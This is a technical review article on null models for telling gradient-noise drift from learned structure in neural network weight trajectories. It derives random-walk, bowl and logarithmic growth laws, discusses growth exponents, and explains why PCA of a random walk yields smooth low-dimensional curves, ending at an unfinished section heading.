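# Null models for telling gradient-noise drift from learned structure in neural network weight trajectories

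## Weight trajectories and what a null model is for

A weight trajectory is the path a neural network's weights, its adjustable numbers, follow during training. The weights often keep changing after performance has settled. *Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) tracked a code model with 1.5 billion weights through two trillion tokens (word fragments) of training. The model's loss, its measure of error, stopped falling within the first 4% of training on tokens dictated by Python's grammar, but the set of neurons responding most to each piece of grammar was still changing at the end.

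A null model is a process that contains no learning of the kind in question. Researchers use it to predict the value a statistic of the weight trajectory would have without that learning. If the null model produces as much movement as the real run, the amount of movement is not evidence of that learning.

Most of a neural network's weights are entries in matrices. A layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, and each entry of W sets how strongly one input affects one output. At each step, minibatch stochastic gradient descent (SGD) draws a random batch of training examples, computes the gradient of the loss on that batch, and moves the weights a short way against the gradient. The learning rate η sets how far they move. Momentum adds a fraction β of the previous step to each new step. Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small proportion at each step, regardless of the data. Checkpoints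 are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training.

The accumulated update ΔW is the current weight matrix minus the same matrix at initialization or an earlier checkpoint. When ΔW is measured from initialization, its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is the distance from initialization. Like any matrix, ΔW is a sum of pieces that each map one input direction to one output direction, and its singular values are the strengths of these pieces. The squared singular values add up to the squared norm, so they show how the distance is divided among directions. The singular values of a purely random matrix form a continuous band called the bulk, and values above the edge of this band are called outliers.

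### Why researchers read movement as a new stage

A network can keep changing while its loss stays flat, so researchers look for markers of progress in the weights themselves. Distance takes the least computation to measure. Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, kept image classifiers at a high learning rate after the validation error had flattened, and the final accuracy improved substantially. The gain seemed to correlate with the weights' distance from initialization, and they suggested using that distance to decide when to lower the learning rate. *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks* (2025) describes five abrupt changes in error and loss that occurred at fixed distances from the origin, the point where all weights are zero, regardless of initialization.

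There is also a theoretical reason why an outlier in the spectrum looks like the moment when learning becomes visible. In the model of *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (2026), a weak learning signal produces no eigenvalue outside the random bulk. Above a threshold, one eigenvalue (a close relative of a singular value) separates from the bulk, and its eigenvector aligns with the signal.

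In *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories*, Xu (2026) applied a similar idea to the whole path. Xu took the differences between successive checkpoints, stacked them ten at a time, and computed the singular values of each stack. In a small language model, the ratio of the second to the third value rose from about 1.2 during fast learning, stayed near a peak of 1.58 to 1.91, and fell below 1.2 around step 7,500 of 10,000. Validation loss levelled off within 200 steps of the fall. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026) goes further and counts every shift in the position of the largest gap as a phase transition.

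The most persuasive evidence comes from comparisons with control runs. Many of these comparisons concern grokking, a sudden rise in test accuracy long after the network has fitted its training set. *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026) tracked one gap in the spectrum of updates and found a steep decline in all 12 runs that grokked and in 1 of 24 controls. The controls are not equally informative. Twelve repeated the grokking tasks without weight decay, so they cannot separate the effect of grokking from that of weight decay. Six others kept weight decay but used tasks that the network does not grok, and the one control that showed a steep decline was among them.

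Other results go the opposite way. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) found that, in two language tasks, the gap between the top two singular values of an attention matrix was still small when the network grokked and kept widening long afterwards. The paper attributes the widening to continued weight decay and calls it a consequence of grokking. In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), runs that only memorized had more concentrated update spectra than runs that generalized. The overall size of the weights is also an inconsistent guide. In *Omnigrok* (2022), it peaked during overfitting and fell as the network generalized, but in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023), it rose through grokking in a network trained without weight decay.

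### Splitting an update into its mean and its noise

The simplest baseline comes from splitting a single update in two, as Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, do with the minibatch gradient. Let m be the average update over all the minibatches that SGD could have drawn at the current weights, and let ξ be the difference between the actual update and m. By construction ξ averages to zero. Write μ for the length of m and σ for the typical (root-mean-square) length of ξ. Suppose that m is the same at every step, and that the noise is independent from step to step with constant σ. After t steps

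ΔW = t·m + (ξ₁ + ξ₂ + … + ξₜ).

Now square the length and take the average. The systematic part contributes μ²t². Products of m with the noise average to zero because the noise does, and products of noise from two different steps average to zero because the steps are independent. Only the t squared noise terms survive, each worth σ². Expected squared distance is therefore

E‖ΔW‖² = μ²t² + σ²t.

The first term describes steady motion in a straight line, and the second describes a free random walk. The diffusion exponent c is the power in "squared distance grows as time to the c", so c = 2 for the first term and c = 1 for the second. The two terms are equal at t = (σ/μ)², after which the first, systematic term is larger.

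If σ/μ = 100, the crossover comes at 10,000 steps. Hoffer and colleagues found the mean step to be typically "orders of magnitude lower than the standard deviation", so this ratio is not extreme. With distances in units of μ, the run develops as follows.

| Steps | Systematic distance | Noise distance | Systematic share of expected squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 1% |
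| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 99% |

If the mean update is constant and the noise is a hundred times larger at every step, each update is almost perpendicular to the direction in which the weights are heading. Yet after a million steps the noise accounts for only about 1% of the squared distance travelled, because independent noise partly cancels while the mean updates add up. Noise can therefore dominate every gradient without the path being a random walk.

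*OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded the gradient noise scale, from which the ratio can be calculated, in more than 400 training runs. The noise scale is the variance of single-example gradients, summed over all weights, divided by the squared length of the mean gradient. Averaging over a batch of B examples divides the variance by B, and the learning rate cancels, so for plain SGD the noise scale divided by B is exactly (σ/μ)². The noise scale reached about a million tokens in language models, tens of thousands of images in image classifiers, and hundreds of images in image-generating diffusion models. With a noise scale of a million tokens, the smallest language-model batch in the study (32,768 tokens) gives a crossover after about 30 steps. An image classifier with a noise scale of 30,000 images and a batch of 32 reaches the crossover after about 940 steps.

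Those figures are probably too low for real runs. The formula assumes that the mean update keeps its direction, but if the direction changes, later updates partly cancel earlier ones. The runs also used the AdamW optimizer, which rescales the gradient separately for each weight, so the ratio for updates differs from the ratio for gradients.

Momentum can also lead to errors in estimating the crossover. In the long run, it multiplies the systematic and random displacements by the same factor, 1/(1 − β), so the crossover doesn't change. But it also smooths individual steps and makes neighboring ones more alike. Using σ/μ measured from these smoothed steps in the formula therefore gives a crossover that is too early, by a factor of 19 at the common setting β = 0.9.

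The noise term can also be wrong. Most training programs use each example once per epoch. Kühn and Rosenow (2023), in *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent*, show that the noise then sums to zero over an epoch if the weights barely move during that epoch. With 1,000 batches per epoch, the correlation between the noise at any two steps in the same epoch is only about −0.001, but there are enough pairs of steps for these correlations to cancel the whole random walk.

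The assumption that σ is constant is also doubtful. In *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?*, Fazla, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026) displaced untrained language models in random directions and measured the gradient variance at each distance. Above a fixed floor, the variance grew as distance to a power between 0.98 and 1.49, and the power was higher in the larger models. A walk whose steps lengthen in this way spreads faster than σ²t.

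Curvature of the loss can instead keep the weights from moving as far as a free random walk would. In *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026) derive that near a minimum, the variance of the weights grows in proportion to the number of steps only along nearly flat directions, and stays bounded along sharply curved ones. The weights of Wilam's code model are consistent with a confined walk of this kind. In the one layer measured, they covered 0.65 of the free-walk distance over 20,000 to 30,000 steps early in training, and 0.30 late. Hoffer and colleagues found that distance grew roughly as the logarithm of time. The free-walk formula is therefore best used as a first estimate of scale.

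### Two opposite meanings of "drift"

In stochastic calculus, "drift" is the systematic part of a random process, written m here. Much of the literature on SGD follows that usage. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) call the early period of training, when the mean gradient is much larger than its fluctuations, the "drift phase", and the later period, when fluctuations dominate, the "diffusion phase". Litman and Guo likewise contrast linear drift with a diffusive random walk, and Xu's "drift speed" is the length of an average update.

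In ordinary speech, to drift is to wander without a destination, which is nearly the opposite of the word's meaning in stochastic processes, where drift is the directed part of the motion. In neuroscience, "representational drift" means that the neurons carrying a representation change over time while behavior stays the same. Wilam uses the word in the neuroscience sense, which doesn't specify whether noise or a steady force drives the change.

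From here on, "noise drift" means weight movement caused by the randomness of minibatch sampling, and "systematic motion" means the movement that remains after averaging over that randomness. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's drift phase is therefore systematic motion.

### Three sources of growth

Distance from initialization can grow through noise drift, systematic motion that brings no new features, and learned structure. Learned structure is weight change that depends on regularities in the data and affects what the network computes. Systematic motion without new features is the easiest of the three to overlook because it can be large, smooth and perfectly reproducible.

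Weight decay alone can move a network far from its initialization. In *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) trained a network on handwritten digits with strong weight decay and a negligible learning rate. Over 200 epochs, the squared norm of the weights fell from 3,100 to 0.00002, while test accuracy stayed at the 10% expected from guessing. The network had by then moved about 56 units from initialization, the full length of its starting weight vector, without learning anything. Several common measures of feature learning, including change in the similarity structure of the network's features, still moved in the direction that usually indicates learning.

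Rescaling is a second mechanism. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found that once networks reached 100% training accuracy, the gradient lined up strongly with a direction that multiplies all the output scores by a common factor, mostly by enlarging the existing weights. The loss keeps falling because larger scores count as greater confidence, but no prediction changes. Optimizers also affect the trajectory when they resize or reshape each update before applying it.

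The boundary with learned structure is blurry. In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025), gradient descent with weight decay λ first fits the data with a solution that generalizes poorly. From about time 1/λ, the weight norm slowly shrinks while the fit holds, and the network reaches a solution that generalizes much better. This slow motion comes from weight decay, yet it changes what the network computes on new inputs. Memorization also blurs the boundary, because Litman and Guo show that directions that only fit random label errors can also contribute a steady push, although under their assumptions it shrinks as one over the square root of the number of training examples.

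Rejecting one null model does not rule out the other explanations. A random-walk null includes only noise drift. If the measured distance grows faster than this null predicts, noise drift alone cannot explain the movement, but rescaling, weight decay and learning all remain possible. Such a rejection can mean little, as in the runs of Prieto and colleagues. They used the full training set at every step, so there was no sampling noise, but much of the late movement was still rescaling.

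The same holds for spectra. Xu compared the supposed noise part of the update spectrum with the Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes large matrices of independent random entries, and found that its relative spread was hundreds of times wider than the law predicts. That rules out independent entries of equal variance. Xu attributes the mismatch to structure that the Adam optimizer gives the noise, which can arise without learning.

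A failure to reject the null model is just as limited, because the analysis may stop before the systematic part is large enough to detect. In the worked example above, the noise term makes up 99% of the expected squared distance after 100 steps, but the systematic part overtakes it at step 10,000.

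## How distance from initialization grows under noise alone

The free random walk assumes that nothing pulls the weights back or blocks them. If the loss surface has slopes and barriers, the same noise produces a different curve of distance against time. Several groups have inferred the loss surface and noise from a measured curve. That inference is risky because different causes can produce the same curve, and some of them involve no noise.

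### Three growth laws

In a free random walk, as shown earlier, distance grows as √t and the diffusion exponent c is 1.

A walk in a quadratic bowl adds a pull toward the minimum. For one weight x, measured from the minimum, and noise ξ of unit size,

x_t = (1 − α)x_{t−1} + ξ_t.

Each step removes a fraction α of the displacement and adds fresh noise. In plain SGD, α is the learning rate multiplied by the curvature of the loss, and weight decay adds a little more. Squaring both sides and averaging gives a rule for the mean squared displacement V:

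V_t = (1 − α)²V_{t−1} + 1.

If the walk starts at the minimum, the solution is

V_t = [1 − (1 − α)²ᵗ] / [α(2 − α)].

For small t, the squared distance is almost exactly t, as in a free walk. For large t, the power of (1 − α) approaches zero, and distance levels off at 1/√(α(2 − α)). With α = 0.001, the plateau is about 22, and distance stops growing as √t after several hundred steps. If measurement starts after the walk has settled, the plateau is √2 times higher, about 32, because the starting point is then also a random position in the bowl.

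The third law treats the loss surface as a random landscape, in which losses at distant points differ more than losses at nearby ones. If the typical difference grows as distance to a power r, the walk must cross barriers of height about dʳ to travel a distance d. The time noise takes to carry the weights over a barrier grows exponentially with the barrier's height, so the time t to travel that distance is roughly exp(dʳ). Solving for distance gives d ~ (log t)^(1/r), which is log t when r = 1.

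| Steps | Free walk | Bowl, α = 0.001 | Random landscape, r = 1 (arbitrary scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 9.5 | 4.6 |
| 500 | 22.4 | 17.8 | 6.2 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 20.8 | 6.9 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 22.4 | 9.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 22.4 | 13.8 |

The laws are easy to tell apart over a long enough run. Between steps 1,000 and 1,000,000, distance grows 32-fold in the free walk, doubles in the random landscape and rises by 8% in the bowl. The laws are much harder to tell apart over a short run. A power law fitted to logarithmic growth gives an exponent of about 2/log t, which is 0.29 near step 1,000 and 0.14 near step 1,000,000.

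The total squared distance is also a sum over many directions with different curvatures. The squared distance plateaus early along sharply curved directions, while along flat ones it keeps growing as in a free random walk. If the number of directions with α below some value a is proportional to aˢ, with s between 0 and 1, and every direction receives equal noise, the total grows as t^(1−s). Ordinary bowls can therefore produce a power law with c below 1 without any barriers.

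### The logarithm in ResNet-44

Hoffer and colleagues brought the random-landscape account to deep learning. They used momentum SGD to train ResNet-44, a 44-layer image classifier, on the small photographs in CIFAR-10. During the initial high-learning-rate phase, distance from initialization grew as the logarithm of the number of updates at every batch size they tried. The slope was steepest at a batch size of 128 and declined for larger batches. All runs lasted the same number of epochs, so the large-batch runs made fewer updates and ended closer to their starting points.

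Logarithmic growth in distance corresponds to r = 1, and they checked this value separately. They moved an untrained network's weights in 1,000 random directions, up to the largest distance reached in training, and recorded the loss. The typical change in loss grew in proportion to distance, as r = 1 requires. But it would also do so on a smooth slope with no barriers, so the check is consistent with a random landscape and does not show that the barriers exist.

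If reaching a wide minimum of width d takes about exp(d) updates, as the barrier argument implies, large-batch training should do worse because it makes too few of them. ResNet-44 reached a validation accuracy of 92.83% with a batch size of 128 and 86.10% with a batch size of 4,096. A higher learning rate and a change to batch normalization, which rescales a layer's signals using batch statistics, raised the large-batch figure to 90.50%. When Hoffer and colleagues also matched the number of updates, it rose to 93.07%. This is good evidence that the number of updates matters, but the same result would follow from any account in which training needs enough steps. The network was also still learning while they measured the logarithmic growth in distance from initialization, so noise was not acting alone.

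### Exponents that change during training

A single displacement curve measured from initialization mixes early and late behavior, so Chen, Qu and Gong (2021), in *Anomalous diffusion dynamics of learning in deep neural networks*, measured displacement within windows of 1,000 steps. In each window, they averaged the squared displacement between points a given number of steps apart (the lag) and fitted a power law in the lag. Their main run trained a ResNet-14 on CIFAR-10 for 24,000 steps using plain SGD with a batch size of 1,024 and a learning rate of 0.1.

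Early in training, the exponent was below 1 at short lags and above 1 at longer ones. From about step 21,000, a single exponent of 0.78 fitted the window, and spreading was still slow in a run ten times as long. Even the late curve's local slope rose above 1 at lags beyond 532 steps, so it was not a pure power law.

Chen and colleagues attribute the fast early phase to a fractal loss surface, which is rough at many scales. Its occasional steep places would produce large gradients and therefore long jumps. In their simulation, a walk with ordinary Gaussian noise on a two-dimensional fractal surface spread quickly at first and slowly after it entered the final minimum. Plain descent can also produce the fast phase. When steady motion is added to a free random walk, c at any moment equals 1 plus the share of squared distance due to the steady motion. So c is 1.5 at the crossover described earlier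 and approaches 2 afterwards.

Two of Chen and colleagues' own results fit this simpler reading. At a learning rate of 0.001, the exponent was 2 during the first 5,000 steps. In the simulation, a smooth convex bowl also gave an exponent close to 2, as expected while the weights move toward the minimum. Chen and colleagues count the bowl result against smooth surfaces because their networks did not have an exponent of 2 at normal learning rates, but descent mixed with noise gives values between 1 and 2 without any long jumps.

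The late exponent of 0.78 also has several possible explanations. Bowls with a range of curvatures produce it if s = 0.22. Ly and Gong (2025), in *Optimization on multifractal loss landscapes*, derive changing exponents from a surface whose roughness varies from place to place. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, compare SGD to diffusion through a porous material, where narrow passages and dead ends slow the spread. In their theory, c near a solution is the spectral dimension divided by the local learning coefficient. The spectral dimension describes how fast the volume of weight settings that SGD can reach grows with time. The local learning coefficient describes how fast the volume of nearby low-loss settings shrinks as the permitted loss decreases. Logarithmic growth is the limiting case. Small fully connected networks that they trained on a synthetic dataset also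 spread quickly at first and then slowly. All these theories allow an exponent below 1, so the exponent does not help to choose between them.

Chen and colleagues also report that the squared displacement was too noisy to use without averaging over a window. That is odd for a free walk with equal noise in every direction. In n such directions, the squared distance has a relative standard deviation across runs of √(2/n), which is 0.4% for 100,000 directions and 45% for ten. Their noisy curves suggest that much of the movement was in a few directions.

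### Trained networks that keep moving

Noise drift is easiest to isolate in a network that has stopped improving. In *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021) resumed training five convolutional networks (three VGG and two ResNet models) that had already been trained on ImageNet. They trained for 10 more epochs with a batch size of 256, momentum of 0.9 and the low learning rates used at the end of the original training. Step length stayed almost constant, while squared distance from the checkpoint where training resumed kept growing as a power of the number of steps.

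To explain the constant step length, they modeled each network as a noisy walk in a quadratic bowl. They assumed that the gradient noise is proportional to the curvature in every direction. Once the walk has settled,

average squared step = η²G / [B(1 − β²)],

where η is the learning rate, B the batch size, β the momentum and G the variance of single-example gradients summed over all weights. Doubling the learning rate doubles the step length, and quadrupling the batch halves it. Kunin and colleagues estimated G from one run of ResNet-18 and used it to predict the step length at other learning rates, batch sizes and momentum values. The predictions matched the measurements closely. The formula contains no average gradient, so a network can keep taking steps of constant length with nothing left to learn.

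Distance also depends on how each step relates to earlier ones. The value of c is 1 if the steps are independent, above 1 if they tend to repeat earlier directions, and below 1 if they tend to undo earlier steps.

This explains a surprising result of the sweeps, in which a larger learning rate lowered the exponent. With momentum, a weight in a curved direction behaves like a mass on a spring with friction. If the curvature is high enough, the weight overshoots the minimum, turns back and undoes part of its earlier movement. Neglecting weight decay, this begins when

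η × curvature > (1 − β)² / [2(1 + β)],

which is 0.0026 at β = 0.9. At the default learning rate of 0.0001, only directions with a curvature above 26 oscillate. At 0.001 the threshold drops to 2.6, so more directions oscillate and more of the movement cancels. Kunin and colleagues describe the result as slower movement through weight space. That is true of the exponent, but each step is also longer at a higher learning rate, so the distance covered in a fixed number of steps need not be smaller.

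The theory explains exponents above 1 less well. Kunin and colleagues attribute them to directions with strong friction, where they expect successive steps to stay positively correlated for a long time. But in a bowl, the correlation that momentum creates fades within tens of steps at β = 0.9, then turns slightly negative as the slope pulls the weight back. A settled walk in a bowl stays within a limited range, so its exponent cannot remain above 1 over thousands of steps. If a fit over that many steps gives c above 1, steady motion is a more likely cause.

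The theory also doesn't explain why the measured exponent rose and fell as the batch size changed. In the theory, batch size only rescales the squared distance, so the exponent should stay the same.

A power law from this experiment is also weak evidence about long-run behavior. At the ResNet settings, a weight in a direction of curvature h takes about 1,000/h steps to relax toward the minimum. Ten epochs are about 50,000 steps, so directions with curvature below 0.02 did not have time to plateau.

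### Measurements in language models

Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, measured late movement in Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints. They followed each model from step 120,000 to step 130,000. The exponent for the weights was 1.1 in the 410-million-weight model and between 0.83 and 0.92 in four larger models with up to 6.9 billion weights.

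These values are close to the free walk's c = 1, but the fits cover only ten intervals of 1,000 steps. A falling learning rate, which is common late in pretraining, also lowers the fitted exponent. If a free walk's steps shrink steadily by a quarter over such a window, the exponent is about 0.90 instead of 1. An exponent of 0.9 therefore doesn't show that anything is confining the weights.

Comparing the weights with the outputs is more informative. Kishino and colleagues recorded the log-probability that each checkpoint assigned to each of 10,000 texts, and treated these values as coordinates. Squared distance in this space grew with an exponent of only 0.15 to 0.33. Late in training, 1,000 steps changed the output distribution by about 0.01 to 0.05 bits per byte of text. Finished 410-million-weight models trained from different random seeds differed by about 0.1 bits per byte.

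They suggest that the path folds up because many weight settings compute the same function. For example, exchanging two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the outputs. A collection of bowls would also give this pattern, because outputs respond most to the sharply curved directions, where movement levels off early, while the flat directions keep adding to the distance between weights. Under either explanation, most of the late movement had little effect on what the models computed.

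Wang, Tang and Qi (2026) measured step correlations more directly in *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, by checking how often a weight's latest change had the same sign as its next movement. Independent changes would agree half the time. In the weight matrices of the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million weights, agreement fell below that level during training. These changes span 1,000 to 5,000 steps, so jitter between neighboring batches can't fully explain the reversals. Agreement in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 also moved toward a level below chance. Such reversals push c below 1, and curvature, barriers and weight decay can all cause them.

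Wang and colleagues also found that biases and normalization weights kept their direction better than the matrices did in 29 of 32 comparisons. The matrices hold nearly all the weights, so an exponent for the whole network mostly describes them and can miss steady motion in the biases and normalization weights.

Noise that strengthens with distance creates the opposite problem, because it can make a walk with no systematic part look like steady or even accelerating motion. If gradient variance grows as distance to a power a, the pattern that Fazla and colleagues found in untrained language models, the mean squared distance V of a noise-only walk obeys dV/dt ∝ V^(a/2). For a below 2, V eventually grows as t^(2/(2−a)), so c is 2 at a = 1 and higher for larger a. Growth this fast requires the growing part of the noise to far exceed its fixed floor. It also requires an optimizer that lets steps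 lengthen with the gradient, which Adam largely prevents by rescaling each update. The possibility of such growth is still a good reason to record step length alongside distance, as Kunin and colleagues did.

### The same curves without noise

Logarithmic growth does not need noise or barriers. Take a single weight w with loss e^(−w), which falls forever as w increases. Following the gradient downhill gives

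dw/dt = e^(−w).

Multiplying both sides by e^w and integrating from w = 0 gives e^w = 1 + t, so w = log(1 + t). The weight reaches 4.6 at t = 100, 9.2 at t = 10,000 and 13.8 at t = 1,000,000, the same numbers as in the random-landscape column above. The loss is 1/(1 + t), so each doubling of time halves the loss and adds about 0.7 to the weight.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that this happens in a much broader setting. They consider linear classifiers on data that a flat boundary can separate perfectly, trained by full-batch gradient descent with a small fixed learning rate and no weight decay. For the usual logistic loss, the weights follow

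w(t) = ŵ log t + a remainder,

and the remainder stays bounded for almost all datasets. The vector ŵ points in the direction that separates the two classes by the widest margin. The weights have no finite resting place, because larger weights always make correct answers more confident and so reduce the loss. In their discussion, Hoffer and colleagues acknowledge that this result offers an explanation for the logarithm they had measured.

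The theorem does not establish which explanation is right for ResNet-44, because it describes linear models after long training, while the logarithmic growth was measured early in a deep network's training. Distance alone does not distinguish the two explanations, but step length and the angle between successive displacements would. In the noise-free case, steps shrink as 1/t and keep pointing in nearly the same direction. In a random landscape with a fixed learning rate, noise keeps the steps long, and their directions vary.

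In deeper networks, the weights can grow as other powers of the logarithm. Prieto and colleagues use the fact that in many networks without bias terms, multiplying all the weights by k multiplies the outputs by kᴸ, where L is the number of layers. In a three-layer network, for example, weights that are 10% larger give outputs that are 33% larger. If the outputs grow roughly as log t, as in the one-weight example, the weights grow roughly as (log t)^(1/L). The random landscape gives the same formula with r in place of L, so fitting the power of the logarithm does not identify the mechanism either.

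This kind of growth can be a large part of late training. In the output layer, Prieto and colleagues measured a cosine of up to 0.9 between the updates and the rescaling direction, which means that up to 81% of the squared update length lay along that direction. When they trained a network on a modular arithmetic task with an optimizer they built to remove the part of the gradient parallel to the current weights, it reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, without the usual period of overfitting. In their runs, rescaling had been delaying generalization while it made the weights larger.

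Networks can still generalize while their weights grow. When Prieto and colleagues replaced softmax, which turns output scores into probabilities, with a numerically safer function, networks generalized without weight decay while their weight norms increased substantially.

*Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026) describes a related case, a toy model of a language model's final layer, again trained by gradient descent without noise. The weights stay roughly proportional to those of a target network, and mainly their norm changes. The loss falls as a power of time.

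Distance from initialization can also plateau for reasons other than noise. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, once the correct score exceeds the others by about 16, rounding removes the smaller terms from the softmax sum. The computed loss becomes exactly zero, the gradient for the correct class vanishes, and growth can stop. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, corrected this error and found that the scores still stopped growing after memorization, because of a balance between weight decay and ε, a small constant that Adam adds to keep its divisions stable. A flat distance curve may therefore reflect a noisy walk in a bowl-shaped loss, a balance of optimizer settings, or a rounding error.

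### What a growth exponent can exclude

An exponent is most useful for rejecting one specific null model, and only when the step length is known. The table assumes the step length stayed constant over the measured period.

| Measured growth | What it excludes | What can still produce it |
|---|---|---|
| c near 2 | A free walk, or a settled walk in a bowl | Descent on the data, rescaling, weight decay |
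| c clearly between 1 and 2 | A free walk alone | Steady motion mixed with noise, or long-lasting correlations between steps |
| c near 1 | Steady straight-line motion as the main part of the distance | A free walk, or steady motion offset by confined noise |
| c well below 1, or logarithmic growth | A free walk | Bowls of different curvatures, barriers, porous low-loss regions |
| Plateau | A free walk, or unlimited growth during the measured period | Confinement by curvature or by weight decay |

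If the steps shrink during the run, the last two patterns could come from noise-free logarithmic growth, a falling learning rate or rounding errors. If the steps lengthen, noise alone can make c close to 2 or higher.

None of these patterns identifies learned structure. The amount of growth can be more informative than its exponent when researchers change only the data. *Data Predictability Shapes Weibull Weight-Scale Growth in Transformer Training* (2026) describes further training of the 70-million-weight Pythia model on increasingly corrupted versions of one text collection. At a fixed learning rate, growth in the squared scale of the weights varied systematically with how predictable the text was. The experiments covered four learning rates, two of them with a single run each, and the size of the effect depended strongly on the learning rate. Growth is therefore not a fair way to compare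 what two models learned from their data if their optimizer settings differed.

An exponent near 1 is also consistent with learning. When steady motion is added to a free walk, c = 1.05 means that the steady motion accounts for 5% of the squared distance. Its length is about 22% of the total distance, because √0.05 ≈ 0.22.

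## Why a random walk looks low-dimensional under principal component analysis

Unlike distance from initialization, principal component analysis (PCA) keeps some of the shape of the path, and researchers use it to draw trajectories and count the directions in which they move. *PCA of High Dimensional Random Walks with Comparison to Neural Network Training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) reports that in earlier studies, a training path looked like a random walk along randomly chosen directions but like a smooth curve under PCA, with 80–90% of its variance in the first few components. This suggested that networks move consistently in a small number of directions, but the paper shows that a pure random walk gives nearly the same picture.

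### From checkpoints to components

PCA treats each checkpoint as a point in a space with one axis per weight. It subtracts the average checkpoint and finds the line along which the points spread out most, which is the first principal component. The second component is the line of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. The PC1 share is the variance along the first component divided by the total variance. It is 100% if all the checkpoints lie on one straight line.

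Principal component analysis needs only the n × n matrix of dot products between the n centered checkpoints. Each eigenvector of this matrix gives the path's position along one component over time, and its eigenvalue gives the variance along that component.

### The 6/(π²k²) law

In a free walk, each checkpoint is the previous one plus a random step, so checkpoint t is a cumulative sum:

x_t = ξ₁ + ξ₂ + … + ξ_t.

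Let each step have an average squared length of 1. In a space with far more dimensions than steps, independent random steps are almost exactly at right angles. The dot product of two different steps is about 0, and that of a step with itself is about 1. Checkpoints s and t share only the steps up to the earlier one, so x_s · x_t ≈ min(s, t). The table of dot products is therefore nearly the same for every walk, even though the steps are random.

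Taking differences undoes a cumulative sum. Once the checkpoints are centered, the inverse of the table is therefore a second difference: it doubles the value at each time and subtracts the two neighboring values. Cosine waves keep their shape under this operation:

2cos(θt) − cos(θ(t − 1)) − cos(θ(t + 1)) = 2(1 − cos θ) cos(θt).

The ends of the walk allow only waves with a whole number of half-cycles in the run, so θ = πk/n for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The eigenvalues of the original table are the inverses of the factor on the right:

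λ_k = 1 / [2(1 − cos(πk/n))] ≈ n²/(π²k²).

Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, the eigenvalues add up to about n²/6. Dividing λ_k by this total gives

share of component k = 6/(π²k²).

| Components | Share of the last one | Cumulative share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.8% | 60.8% |
| 2 | 15.2% | 76.0% |
| 3 | 6.8% | 82.7% |
| 4 | 3.8% | 86.5% |
| 12 | 0.4% | 95% |
| 60 | 0.02% | 99% |

The law does not depend on the number of weights or the length of the run. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions and found excellent agreement with it.

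In their own derivation, they replace the matrix at the second-difference step with a circular one, which joins the end of the walk to its beginning. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that published the paper, complained of an "extremely precarious level of rigor". The complaint was fair, because a walk that returns to its start has two leading components with 30% of the variance each. But the cosine solution above is exact for an open walk, so the law holds without this approximation.

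Because later components hold such low shares of the variance, any count of "dimensions" is risky. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional Execution Manifolds in Transformer Learning Dynamics*, reported that small transformers trained on modular arithmetic collapse onto a surface of three or four dimensions. A free random walk already has 83% of its variance in three components and 87% in four if its noise spreads over far more directions than the walk has steps.

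### Smooth curves from random steps

The eigenvectors also give the path's position along component k at time t:

√(2λ_k/n) · cos(πkt/n).

For a walk of 1,000 unit steps, the first component moves once from +14.2 to −14.2. The second starts at +7.1, falls to −7.1 halfway through and returns to +7.1. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting the second against the first gives a parabola. Plotting the third against the first gives an S-shaped cubic. These plots of one cosine against another are called Lissajous curves. They are smooth because PCA is fitted to the completed path, so its leading directions are those in which this particular walk happened to move most slowly and widely.

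The parabola is easy to misread as a process that advances steadily along one direction while a second quantity changes and then reverts. Vaintrob (2025) describes making this kind of mistake in *the purposeful drunkard*. Vaintrob and Nina Panickssery were studying a network trained on modular addition, using a sampler that explores nearby weights by combining gradient steps with added noise. Their large-scale measurements suggested that the sampler had settled, but its first two principal components traced a strange, regular shape. They wrongly concluded that the sampler must still be moving systematically in some hidden direction.

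Vaintrob later ran PCA on simulated random walks and saw similar shapes. A walk in five dimensions still looked random, but one with 250 points in 25 dimensions looked surprisingly orderly, and in 500 dimensions the path was a clean arc.

A turning point in the second component can still be meaningful. One commenter on Vaintrob's post suggested, with only a partial proof, that when a process develops in stages, the first component acts as a "developmental clock" and the turning point falls at the midpoint of development rather than of elapsed time. Even without stages, uneven steps can move the turning point toward the period with the longest steps. Repeating the PCA on a shorter window is a simple check. In a free walk with equal steps, the turning point moves to the middle of the new window, whereas a real event stays at the same training step.

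### What moves the share away from 61%

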